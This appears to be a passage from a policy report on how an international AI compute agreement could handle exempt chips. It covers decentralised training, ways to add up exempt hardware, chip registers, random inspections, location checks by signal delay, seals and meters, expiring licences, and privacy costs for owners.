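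A strict agreement would restrict training runs well below the frontier, so distance to the frontier is the wrong measure for it. Covenant-72B used nearly half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the draft would ban a run, and almost 50 times the 10^22 FLOP above which a run would need approval. It also used more than the 10^23 FLOP that the draft would allow for further training of older models. Further training is also getting easier to spread across many devices. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) describes a way to adapt open models on consumer GPUs over the internet that was more than 40 times as fast as uncompressed training, with results at least as good.

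Epoch AI's forecast also assumes that large companies will keep using large data centres because these are more efficient. An agreement that restricted those data centres would weaken the incentive to use them. It would also stop the frontier from advancing, at least in the size of training runs, so pooled training would have a fixed target.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that a size limit alone would not stop a determined developer. The paper recommends limits based on memory as well as speed, and registers of chips.

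### Two earlier cases of clustering

The United States faced this problem in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of fast computers. It rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, exporters needed an American licence to send a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

The rating added up the processors inside one machine, but not separate machines connected by an ordinary local network. By then researchers had shown that such machines could work together. In 1994, Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker built a cluster called Beowulf for NASA from 16 ordinary PC processors, and other laboratories soon copied the design. A buyer could therefore import several computers below the limit and combine them into a system above it.

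Clusters with slow links did well on problems that split into independent parts, but badly on many weather and weapons simulations, in which the processors have to exchange results constantly. Ordinary training also requires constant exchange, while inference can be split into largely independent parts. Low-communication training methods are reducing this difference.

In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, called the export system ineffective because it rated individual computers and did not address clusters. In January 2001 the government announced that it would raise the limit to 85,000 MTOPS, more than 40 times the 1996 figure, without adding a rule for clusters. The increase was also a response to faster ordinary processors, since the old limit would soon have covered common office equipment.

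In the second case, the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, built a supercomputer largely from games consoles. Its Condor Cluster, completed in 2010, linked 1,760 PlayStation 3s with 168 GPUs and a set of ordinary servers. It could perform about 500 trillion operations a second, and its tasks included processing radar images. It cost about $2 million, which the laboratory said was at most a tenth of the price of a comparable system. A single H100 now performs about twice as many operations a second, though at lower precision.

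Sony made the consoles less useful for this purpose in April 2010, when a software update removed the option to install another operating system. The laboratory could skip the update on its own consoles, but it would have had trouble finding replacements. A manufacturer can therefore make a consumer product harder to use in clusters, as Nvidia did by reducing the RTX 5090 D's speed at AI arithmetic.

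An exemption for games consoles would have covered all of the Condor Cluster except its GPUs and servers. A rule that added up the consoles would easily have caught the cluster, because one owner kept them all in one building.

### Four ways to add up exempt items

An aggregation rule has to specify which exempt items are counted together. The table compares four such rules. Three use a limit of 16 H100-equivalents per owner, site or network, and the fourth caps the total of all exempt chips in a country.

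| Case | By owner | By site | By network | By country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studio with 100 linked RTX 5090s in one building | Counted | Counted | Counted | Uses up the national total |
| Company with ten H100s in each of five cities, not linked | Counted | Exempt | Exempt | Uses up the national total |
| Twenty firms with four H100s each in one rented hall, not linked | Exempt | Counted | Exempt | Uses up the national total |
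| 10,000 people training one model with a gaming card each | Exempt | Exempt | Counted | Uses up the totals of their countries |

An owner rule works best for the largest runs, because few organisations have enough chips for one. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only around a dozen companies own enough data centres to supply a frontier run, even one spread over many locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips are installed.

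The rule would have to treat subsidiaries as part of their parent company. Otherwise a company could get a new allowance for each subsidiary it set up, as the American exception for buyers of up to about 1,700 H100s a year would have permitted. The rule would also have to cover customers who rent chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a training run among cloud providers to splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit. Each provider sees only a small customer, so somebody has to add up the rentals across providers. Transformer suggests having providers share information to do this.

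A site rule would be simpler for owners, who would only have to count the chips in a building. It would also cover a rented hall where a few technicians could connect 20 firms' chips with fast cables in an afternoon. But chips no longer have to be at the same site to train a model together. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart at over 96 per cent of the speed of a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a run 100 times the size of Grok 4's, spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The fibre network between them would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres. Each of those sites would far exceed a limit of 16 H100-equivalents. But if the limit were, say, 100,000 chips, one company could run several sites just below it as a single cluster.

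The draft agreement already combines a site rule with a network rule. It treats chips as one cluster if they share a location, are linked at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work on a common task. The 25-gigabit threshold is now far too high to catch low-communication training. Google's run used 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and volunteers for Pluralis-8B were asked for only 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would group many households with fast broadband into one vast cluster.

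The draft therefore depends on its third condition, that the chips work on a task together. Legally, this covers even 10,000 volunteers with one card each. It would also have covered INTELLECT-1, whose groups of eight H100s were each small enough to be exempt. But like the INF Treaty's rule that boosters be used only for research, the condition depends on what the chips are used for, and nobody can tell from outside what a home internet connection is being used for. The condition would work best against public projects such as Pluralis-8B, which advertise for participants and publish their progress.

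A limit on each country's total of exempt chips would apply regardless of who owns the chips or how they are linked. The IAEA uses a limit of this kind for small quantities of nuclear material. One weakness for chips is that gaming cards would use up any reasonable total almost immediately, since 5,000 RTX 5090s are as fast at training arithmetic as about 1,060 H100s. The limit could therefore cover only small clusters of AI chips, not gaming cards. Another weakness is that a network can cross borders. If each country could exempt 1,000 H100-equivalents, the combined allowances of 12 countries would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, assuming no loss from slow links. The parties would have to consider the worldwide sum when setting national limits.

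An owner rule and a site rule together would catch the first three cases in the table but miss the volunteers, who are the hardest group to count and so far the least productive. The 330 machines that joined Pluralis-8B, with the operator's help, performed about 3 per cent of the operations that the draft would allow in a single approved run.

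## How could inspectors check that exempt hardware stays within its exemption?

A rule that adds up exempt chips is of little use unless somebody can find out where the chips are and whether their owners have linked them. Once an owner has installed exempt hardware, inspectors may need to confirm four things:

- It is still where the owner declared it.
- Nobody has joined it to other chips.
- Nobody has altered it.
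- It runs only permitted work.

Location is the easiest to check and the type of work is the hardest. Few exemptions need all four checks.

| Exemption | Location | Links to other chips | Alterations | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few gaming cards per owner | No | Only for bulk buyers | Only for cards with reduced AI speed | No |
| AI clusters up to 16 H100-equivalents | Yes | Yes | No | Only to enforce the limit on further training of old models |
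| Larger university clusters | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chips with an approved model built in | No | No | On samples, at the factory | No |
| Ordinary chips in closed groups, for inference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary chips exempted for inference need every check, because their owner could train a model on them just by loading different software. A chip with a model built into its circuits needs hardly any checks after it leaves the factory.

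### Sales records and chip registers

A chip register would work much like a country's register of cars. The maker would give each chip a serial number and report the first buyer, and later owners would report when they move, sell or scrap the chip. Inspectors could then add up the chips under each name or address and look into any total above the limit.

A register shows who should have a chip, but not how the chip is being used. A register of AI chips is fairly cheap to run because few factories make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 ways to control chips, counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make advanced chips in 2023. It rates registers as a near-term option, meaning they need engineering work but no new science.

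The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires serial numbers, where available, only for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. For loose chips, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to be unaccounted for once the larger clusters are registered.

That may be optimistic. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Some of the other 4.5 million belong to smaller companies that researchers know about, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. The gap should shrink because AI chips typically last only a few years, but it would still exist when a new agreement took effect.

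A full register of gaming cards is impractical. Shops could instead report anyone who buys more than 20 top cards a year, about half the number that would exceed the draft's threshold. A buyer could avoid being reported by using several shops and names, so the reports would mostly catch careless buyers.

### How many sites would inspectors have to visit?

Inspectors arrive at short notice, count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the register and follow the cables to see what they connect to. They can also look for opened cases and replaced parts. Inspections need no new technology, so governments could start them immediately, and the main cost is labour.

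Inspectors can save labour by visiting a random sample of sites. Suppose a country has 1,000 exempt sites and 20 of them, or 2 per cent, are breaking the rules. The chance that a sample of *n* sites includes at least one of the 20 is:

1 − (980/1,000 × 979/999 × 978/998 × …), with *n* fractions in the brackets

The table gives the result for 20 violators and for smaller numbers.

| Sites visited | 20 violators | 5 violators | 1 violator |
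|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65% | 23% | 5% |
| 100 | 88% | 41% | 10% |
| 138 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| 200 | 99% | 67% | 20% |

If each visit took two inspectors two days, 138 visits would take 552 person-days, or about two and a half years of one person's work. That is a modest effort for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 20 violators.

Random visits are much worse at finding a single violator. With 100 visits a year, one cheating site would have a 41 per cent chance of being visited within five years. But a lone cluster of 16 H100s can't do much, since it needs two years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A large pool is more dangerous but easier to find. If 62 such clusters had secretly linked up, 100 random visits would have a more than 99 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them.

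These figures assume that inspectors recognise a violation whenever they visit a violator's site. If they did so only half the time, 100 visits would have a 64 per cent chance of exposing at least one of the 20 violators, instead of 88 per cent. Advance warning could easily cause inspectors to miss that many violations, because an owner can unplug a cable in a minute.

The Chip Security Act, a current American bill, would require checks on advanced AI chips sent abroad, and one of the permitted methods is "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that visits have to be random or at very short notice, or owners will move the evidence first. Rehman has no legal background, but the point is sound, because the word "periodic" would allow surprise visits without requiring them.

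Challenge inspections complement random ones. One government names a site it suspects, perhaps after a tip from an employee, and inspectors go there. Under the draft agreement, the Executive Council approves these inspections, and it needs consensus to act. That wording would apparently let the United States or China block inspections of its own sites, where they would matter most.

### Location checks based on signal delay

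A chip can also help to prove its own location, because no signal travels faster than light. The check has four steps:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took, which sets a maximum distance to the chip.
4. Other servers repeat the test, and the chip must be within the maximum distance of each one.

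For example, a reply that arrives after 2 milliseconds can have travelled at most 600 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. If a server in Singapore gets such a reply, the chip can't be in Beijing, because light would need about 30 milliseconds for that round trip. Slow equipment on the way only makes a chip look farther away than it is.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such a system, with several dozen servers, would cost less than $1 million over several years. The review rates the software version as near-term. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that developers have demonstrated it on H100s. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to protect its TPUs from theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

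Scher and Thiergart identify the secret key as the main weakness. If somebody extracted it, another machine could answer in the chip's place.

The method is also imprecise. The engineer Tim Fist said it gives a chip's location at the country level, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*. That would help enforce a national total for exempt chips, but it would not show that an owner had moved two exempt clusters into the same building. A limit for each site would still need inspections.

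### The American bill and Nvidia's own software

American lawmakers became interested in location checks because of chip smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security has so few resources that it has found smuggling almost impossible to stop, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would let the Commerce Department choose among inspections, statements from companies and signal-based checks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says the company's staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*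 (2026) reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The demonstrations on H100s make Foster's account plausible.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet voted on the package. The March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so the requirement might not apply until the end of 2027.

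On 30 November Nvidia said that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American audits. The software could give inspectors useful records, but other governments would have to trust an American company's product. A treaty would need a version that all parties could examine.

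Neither measure would do much about gaming cards. The bill excludes consumer hardware, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and Nvidia's requirement applies to companies that rent out chips.

### Seals, cameras and meters

Inspectors could check that nobody has joined an exempt cluster to others by allowing it only one slow connection to the outside, sealing the unused network ports, photographing the cabling and perhaps leaving a camera. On the next visit they would look for broken seals and new cables. The IAEA already monitors nuclear facilities this way, with more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 cameras.

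Scher and Thiergart think that limiting outside links would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. But a seal reveals tampering only when someone inspects it, and the 62 linked clusters could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, long before a yearly visit. A camera or an electronic seal that reports at once would shorten the delay but cost more. Limits built into the chips are much further from being ready, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as speculative.

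An electricity meter can set an upper limit on how much computing a site has done. An H100 that draws one kilowatt and runs at the speed the draft assumes performs about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP for each kilowatt-hour:

10^24 ÷ (3.56 × 10^18) = about 281,000 kilowatt-hours

If the electricity meter at a site with H100s showed that it used only 50,000 kilowatt-hours in a year, the site could have done at most about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That reading would rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP without revealing anything about the owner's work. Inspectors would have to know which chips the site had, because newer ones do more computing with the same electricity.

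A power meter alone can't show whether a busy site is training AI or, for example, running a climate simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power measurements raise false alarms.

A network meter has a similar limit. In the earlier example of 256 H100s running a 70-billion-parameter model, the text leaving the cluster could reach about 620 GB a day. If the cluster instead joined a training run and exchanged updates after every 500 rounds, it would send about 3,500 GB a day. Inspectors could notice the difference, but the owner could bring the total below the maximum for text by compressing the updates to a sixth of their size.

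### Finding out what work the chips did

Software trained on examples of known jobs can estimate what a cluster is doing from measurements such as power draw, network traffic, and processor and memory use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a test in which such software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Cloud companies could use it now, since they already collect much of the data.

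A guess that is right 95 per cent of the time still produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose the software monitored the 1,000 exempt sites and was equally accurate for violators and honest owners:

- 20 violators × 95% = 19 correct alarms
- 980 honest sites × 5% = 49 false alarms

Only 28 per cent of the alarms would be correct, which is far too few to justify a penalty, but the alarms would help inspectors choose which sites to visit. Inspectors who went to all 68 flagged sites would find 19 violators, compared with one or two in a random sample of the same size.

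The actual benefit would probably be smaller. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against owners who disguise their work, and Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying work from outside measurements will be difficult when a government is trying to cheat. They think it might work if inspectors had temporary access to the owner's code and could collect correctly labelled examples. The draft also allows small amounts of training, so detecting training does not prove a violation.

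Inspectors can get stronger evidence by rerunning declared work. The owner logs every job and saves copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors pick parts of the log at random, repeat the calculations on another cluster and see whether they get essentially the same result. If 5 per cent of the entries were false, checking 60 random entries would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one false entry.

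The inspectors then add up the chip-hours that the verified jobs used. The remaining chip-hours have to be too few for a banned run. For example, the company laboratory with 64 H100s in a university building has 560,640 chip-hours available in a year.

| Run to rule out | Chip-hours it needs | Share of the year the laboratory must account for |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 281,000 | 50% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 28,100 | 95% |
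| 10^22 FLOP | 2,810 | 99.5% |

Inspectors could rule out the largest run fairly easily, because half the records would be enough. To enforce the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of old models, they would need nearly complete records, which few university clusters are likely to have.

Rerunning also requires a cluster that both the owner and the inspectors trust not to leak secrets or fake results. Scher and Thiergart say that this will be hard to achieve and that work on it must begin early. Cryptographic proofs that a chip did only the declared training could eventually make the task easier, but they still need research.

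### Licences that expire

Inspectors could avoid looking for missing chips if the chips stopped working without approval. An authority would send each chip an expiring licence, which is a signed permission to run for a certain time or amount of computing. The chip would check the signature and count down the time or computing left. If the owner lost the exemption or didn't ask for a renewal, the chip would slow down or stop. One proposal would cut the chip's performance to 1 per cent of normal.

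A licence reveals almost nothing about the owner's work. It limits how long or how much a chip can run, but can't tell permitted work from banned work. The extra circuits need not take up much space either. One design uses 10,000 small blocks, each with up to 40,000 transistors:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

That is 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. The larger cost is designing and testing new chips. Intel already sells some processor features in a similar way, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that a version fit for a treaty still needs research.

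The main political objection is that whoever issues the licences could switch off chips that another country's hospitals and banks depend on. Some proposals would require several governments to approve each decision, but then one of them could protect a cheat by refusing to let a licence lapse.

The United States is not moving toward such licences. In 2025, Reuters reported that Foster was planning a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. But the Chip Security Act includes a clause that nothing in it should be read as requiring kill switches or other mechanisms that may limit what a chip can do, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a page by CAIS Action Fund advocating for the bill.

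### Nvidia's mining limiter

A restriction on gaming cards shows how quickly such a control can fail. In early 2021 the cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed without slowing games.

Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a driver that lifted the limit on some cards. The company fixed the mistake and added limiters to other models that May. A year later, a mining company released software that restored full speed on most of the restricted cards.

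The limiter made mining less profitable for a while, which may have been enough for Nvidia. An arms agreement would need a restriction to hold for years, and a government trying to defeat it would have far more money and expertise than a mining company. The limiter was also especially fragile because it had to recognise mining and slow only that. Permanently disabling circuits would be harder to reverse. If an agreement exempted cards such as the RTX 5090 D, inspectors should therefore test samples from shops and find out how Nvidia had reduced the cards' AI speed.

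Protections designed for more serious threats have failed too. Intel's SGX was meant to keep data safe even from the computer's owner, but researchers repeatedly found weaknesses in it. It would be unwise to let an exemption depend entirely on a technical protection in hardware that the owner keeps.

### How soon could stronger methods be ready?

Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that robust controls on chips would take two to five years to develop. The estimate assumes that capable governments may try to break the controls in secret but would face serious consequences if caught. Less secure versions might take only months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since the estimate was published in 2024, so they started the count in late 2025, which gives a range of late 2027 to late 2030.

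Replacing old chips with new ones that have the controls might then take another four years. Scher and colleagues hope that adding the controls to existing chips would take one or two years, provided governments already knew where the chips were. The controls would then come into widespread use between about 2028 and 2032.

Since 2025, location checks have moved from proposals to demonstrations, and a bill on them is near passage. There has been less progress on controlling what chips do. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of a secure add-on processor in under two years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed such processors in a category that lacks working prototypes.

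An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely on registers, visits, seals and meters. Scher and Thiergart similarly write that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

### Privacy and the burden on owners

Owners have good reasons to dislike these checks. A register shows who has valuable equipment and where it is. Rerunning a hospital's work could expose patient records, and a company's training code may be its main trade secret. A control that lets inspectors into a chip might also let in criminals or foreign spies. Nvidia's stated position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

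The strength of these objections depends on the method. The CAIS Action Fund argues that signal-based location checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. The argument is convincing for a check that only shows which country a chip is in. It would be less convincing if the authority also kept a list of owners and addresses, which an exemption for small clusters would probably require.

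Under the draft agreement, inspectors who review a training run may not take data or storage devices away. The draft also allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites such as military data centres, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues concede that owners of other sites might consider this unfair. A university could reasonably object to admitting inspectors if an intelligence agency with more chips did not have to.

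Technology may eventually reduce the conflict. Some newer chips, including the H100, can run a program in a protected area and produce a signed statement about it without revealing the data. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this did not yet work across several GPUs, which is how most large models run.

Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. Any checks on gaming cards should therefore be limited to bulk sales and commercial sites.

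The burden of inspection on small owners can be a bigger problem than privacy. A professor with two servers doesn't have a technology company's lawyers and technicians to deal with inspectors. An occasional visit seems reasonable for such an owner, but keeping complete logs of every job would probably take more effort than moving the work to a monitored data centre.

### When monitoring cancels out the exemption

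An exemption saves work only to the extent that it removes checks. If inspectors had to watch an exempt inference cluster all day, read its logs and rerun its jobs, its owner would be no better off than the owner of a counted cluster. Inspectors could be worse off, because exempt chips might be scattered over many small sites instead of a few large ones.

The difference in cost can be large. The United States places two resident inspectors in each commercial nuclear power plant. At that rate, 1,000 exempt sites would need 2,000 inspectors, while the sample of 138 short visits would need fewer than three inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect monitoring costs to rise as agreements cover smaller amounts of computing.

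An exemption saves the most effort when something other than monitoring limits the danger, such as a small number of chips or a model fixed in the circuits. Inspectors then need only a few visits to confirm a simple fact, such as how many chips are in a room. If the danger depends on what the owner chooses to run, inspectors can't safely drop the checks, but light monitoring may miss a violation and heavy monitoring removes most of the exemption's benefit.

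Even if owners of exempt hardware must accept inspections, an exemption can be worth having if it spares them some other burden. A hospital might accept a sealed network link and a power meter so that it could keep its chips on site and avoid moving patients' records to a distant data centre.
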